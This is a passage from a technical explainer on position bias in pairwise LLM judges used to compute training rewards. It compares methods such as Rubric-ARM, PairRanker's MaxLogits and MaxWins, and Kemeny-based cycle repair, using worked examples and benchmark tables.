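A strong slot preference would also interfere with the filter in *Writing-Zero*, which drops a prompt if the rewards in its group are too lopsided. For a group of 16, the limit is 12 answers on one side. In 16 independent comparisons of equal answers, an unbiased judge exceeds the limit 2% of the time, while a judge with an order part of 2 exceeds it 89% of the time. With such a judge, the policy would train mostly on prompts where its answers differ a lot. The judge in *Writing-Zero* was close to balanced by then, so the effect was presumably small.

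Under their rule for repeated votes, an answer gets +1 only if it wins every vote. A developer could use this rule to guard against position bias by taking two votes and swapping the order of the answers between them. An answer would then have to win from both positions to earn the reward.

### Collecting rewards in both orders

Xu, Liu and colleagues use Rubric-ARM, which had the smallest order gap of the five judges compared above, to train a policy. They have the policy write a reference answer, sample several others and generate one list of criteria for the prompt. The judge then compares each sampled answer with the reference in both orders, using the same criteria each time. A sampled answer's reward is the fraction of its two comparisons that it wins, so it can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

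An appendix to the same paper instead describes randomising the order when collecting rewards. The two procedures give the same reward on average, but the difference matters for a judge that always picks the first slot. The first procedure gives every answer 0.5, so the policy learns nothing. The second gives each answer 0 or 1 depending on the random order, so the policy learns from noise.

They also train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without computing a reward during training. They label each pair in both orders and keep it only if the verdicts agree. This removes pairs whose winner depended on the order, but it also removes many close pairs, from which the policy might have learned finer distinctions.

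Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with rewards from Rubric-ARM raised its average score on a set of instruction-following and preference benchmarks from 46.8 to 55.4. The same training with RM-R1, a judge with a larger order gap, raised the score to 52.3. Rubric-ARM is also the more accurate judge on most benchmarks, so the 3.1-point difference can't be attributed to its handling of order.

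### Picking the best of eight answers

Eight answers form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair takes 28 runs in one order and 56 in both. A sequential pass compares the current best answer with the next one on the list and keeps the winner, which takes only 7 runs in one order and 14 in both.

Judging each pair in only one order can select the wrong answer. Suppose seven answers have a score of 0 and one has a score of 1.5, and the judge has no randomness and an order part of 2 that favours the first slot. If a single pass through the list always puts the current best answer in the first slot, a challenger must lead by more than 2 to replace it. None does, so the first answer on the list wins. The best answer therefore wins only if it starts there, which happens one time in eight when the list order is random. If the judge favours the second slot instead, every challenger wins and the pass returns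 the last answer on the list. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the order part, so the best answer wins from any position.

Comparing all 28 pairs in one order doesn't fix this. The model still picks whichever answer comes first, so an answer's number of wins depends only on how often it came first. In this example, 14 well-chosen runs give a better result than all 28 pairs run in one order.

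PairRanker, the ranker in *LLM-Blender*, fills a matrix with the log-odds for every ordered pair of answers. Jiang and colleagues' default rule, MaxLogits, sums an answer's log-odds differences against all rivals. They also offer MaxWins, which counts the comparisons an answer wins across both slots, and a sequential pass, which reads only the matrix entries it needs.

The three pairwise preferences can be inconsistent even after using both orders cancels the slot preference. For example, with no order part, the content parts could be 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for C over A, which form a cycle.

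| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogits, sum of differences | 3 | −2 | −1 | A |
| MaxWins, comparisons won out of 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| Sequential pass, list A, B, C | | | | C |
| Sequential pass, list B, C, A | | | | A |
| Sequential pass, list C, A, B | | | | B |

In a cycle of three, the last answer on the list always wins, because it meets the one answer it beats. MaxWins also loses information when order has a large effect on the model's preferences. If the answer in the first slot wins every comparison, all answers have the same number of wins, whereas MaxLogits still uses the size of the differences.

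Jiang and colleagues shuffle the list before the pass, which prevents a systematic advantage for one source of answers, but a new shuffle can produce a different winner. They also try several passes and choose the answer that wins most often. With eight answers, four passes take 56 runs if no comparisons are reused, the same as the full matrix. In their tests, repeated passes do well when few comparisons are available, and MaxLogits overtakes them as the number grows.

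In practice, the methods gave very similar results. The table shows the quality of the chosen texts, measured against reference texts with ROUGE-1 for news summaries and CIDEr for sentences written from a given set of words.

| Task and writer | Default output | Sequential pass | MaxWins | MaxLogits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, PEGASUS | 44.56 | 47.29 | 47.29 | 47.39 |
| Summaries, GPT-3 | 37.96 | 40.41 | 40.37 | 40.48 |
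| Sentences, T5-large | 15.48 | 15.93 | 15.91 | 15.86 |
| Sentences, GPT-3 | 11.12 | 13.85 | 13.76 | 14.07 |

Jiang and colleagues describe MaxLogits as much better than MaxWins, but these figures show small differences, and on one task MaxLogits comes last. Nearly all of the gain comes from selecting among the answers, whichever method is used. After they shuffled the order in training, the ranker gave the same preference in both orders for more than 90% of pairs. Even at 92%, the preference would change with the order for about two of the 28 pairs among eight answers, so running both orders is still worthwhile when the leading answers are close.

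### Turning inconsistent verdicts into a ranking

Comparing each answer only with one reference gives a crude reward when the verdict is a plain win or loss. Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead compare the sampled answers with each other and reward each one in proportion to its number of wins. They argue that generative judges are best at making comparisons. When they trained a generative judge and a scalar model on the same data, the generative judge was clearly better at ranking pairs, but it lost most of its advantage when they used its verdict probability as the reward. They attribute this to the probabilities, which tend to collapse towards 0 or 1 after the judge writes out its reasoning.

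Replacing the probability with a reward based on rankings raised the trained policy's score from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, two tests of open-ended chat. A preference for one slot may explain part of the gain. The probability reward always presented the policy's answer as "Response A", so such a preference would have shrunk the differences between the rewards for better and worse answers. Computing the probability reward in both orders would show how much of the gain this explains.

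Their method first asks the judge about the same pair several times and takes a majority vote. It then resolves cycles with a procedure based on the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. The procedure settles the pair with the largest margin first, adds whatever follows from it, and moves on to the next largest. Suppose A beats B by 5 votes to 0, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2. The first two results put A above C, so the procedure overrules the third. Without this step, each answer has one win and all three get the same reward. With it, A has 2 wins, B has 1 and C has 0.

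Neither voting nor cycle repair removes an order effect. Voting strengthens a slot preference because the repeated questions use identical inputs. With an order part of 2, the first of two equal answers wins a single verdict 88% of the time and a majority of five 98.6% of the time. If the lower-numbered answer also always appears first, four equal answers will average 2.64, 1.88, 1.12 and 0.36 wins from single verdicts, and voting widens these gaps. The result is a ranking by number, usually without any cycles to repair.

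Taking half the votes in each order would fix this without adding runs. Any remaining cycle would more likely reflect the judge's view of the answers, and the developer could decide whether to overrule it.

### The cost of comparing, and scoring answers singly

Rewards take a lot of compute because training requires them for every prompt in every step. The table lists the number of model runs per prompt when every comparison uses both orders and one verdict.

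| Method | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 56 | 240 |
| Compare each answer with one reference | 16 | 32 |
| Compare each answer with four references | 64 | 128 |
| Score each answer alone | 8 | 16 |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by ranking the sampled answers against a small set of reference answers, which they call anchors. They say this takes m·n comparisons for m answers and n anchors, instead of the m log m needed for sorting. For 16 answers, comparing every pair once to count wins takes 120 comparisons, sorting takes about 64, and using four anchors also takes 64. At that size, anchors need fewer comparisons than sorting only if there are fewer than four of them.

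Scoring two answers separately takes half as much compute as comparing them in both orders, and it rules out position bias. A developer can still use preference pairs to train the scorer. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for image generation and editing. The model writes criteria for one image, checks the image against them and gives a score. In training, it evaluates both images of a preference pair separately, eight times each. An evaluation earns a reward if it scores the preferred image above the other image's average score, or the rejected image below it, by a set margin.

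They first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry probability, which kept rising as the gap between the two scores grew, even when the order was already right. Training then pushed the scores towards the two ends of the scale. A policy learning from such scores would face the same problem as with a strong slot preference, because answers crowded at one end get nearly equal rewards. With the margin rule, the reward stops growing once the gap is wide enough. Adding this stage to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on pairs without tied scores from 70.1% to 71.2% on one image-generation benchmark and from 65.8% to 67.9% on another.

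Single scores also have weaknesses as rewards. Jia and colleagues compared their pairwise judge with a scalar model, which gives each answer a single score. The scalar model was more accurate on their writing tests, with 64.7% against the judge's 57.5% on one of them. But the base model trained with the scalar reward scored 2.83 on their writing benchmark, against 3.84 with the pairwise judge, and its answers contained about seven times as much self-justifying text. The two runs also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judge. Human evaluators compared a second pair of models, both trained from a fine-tuned model, and the pairwise version won 28 comparisons, lost 18 and tied 120. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly one time in five.
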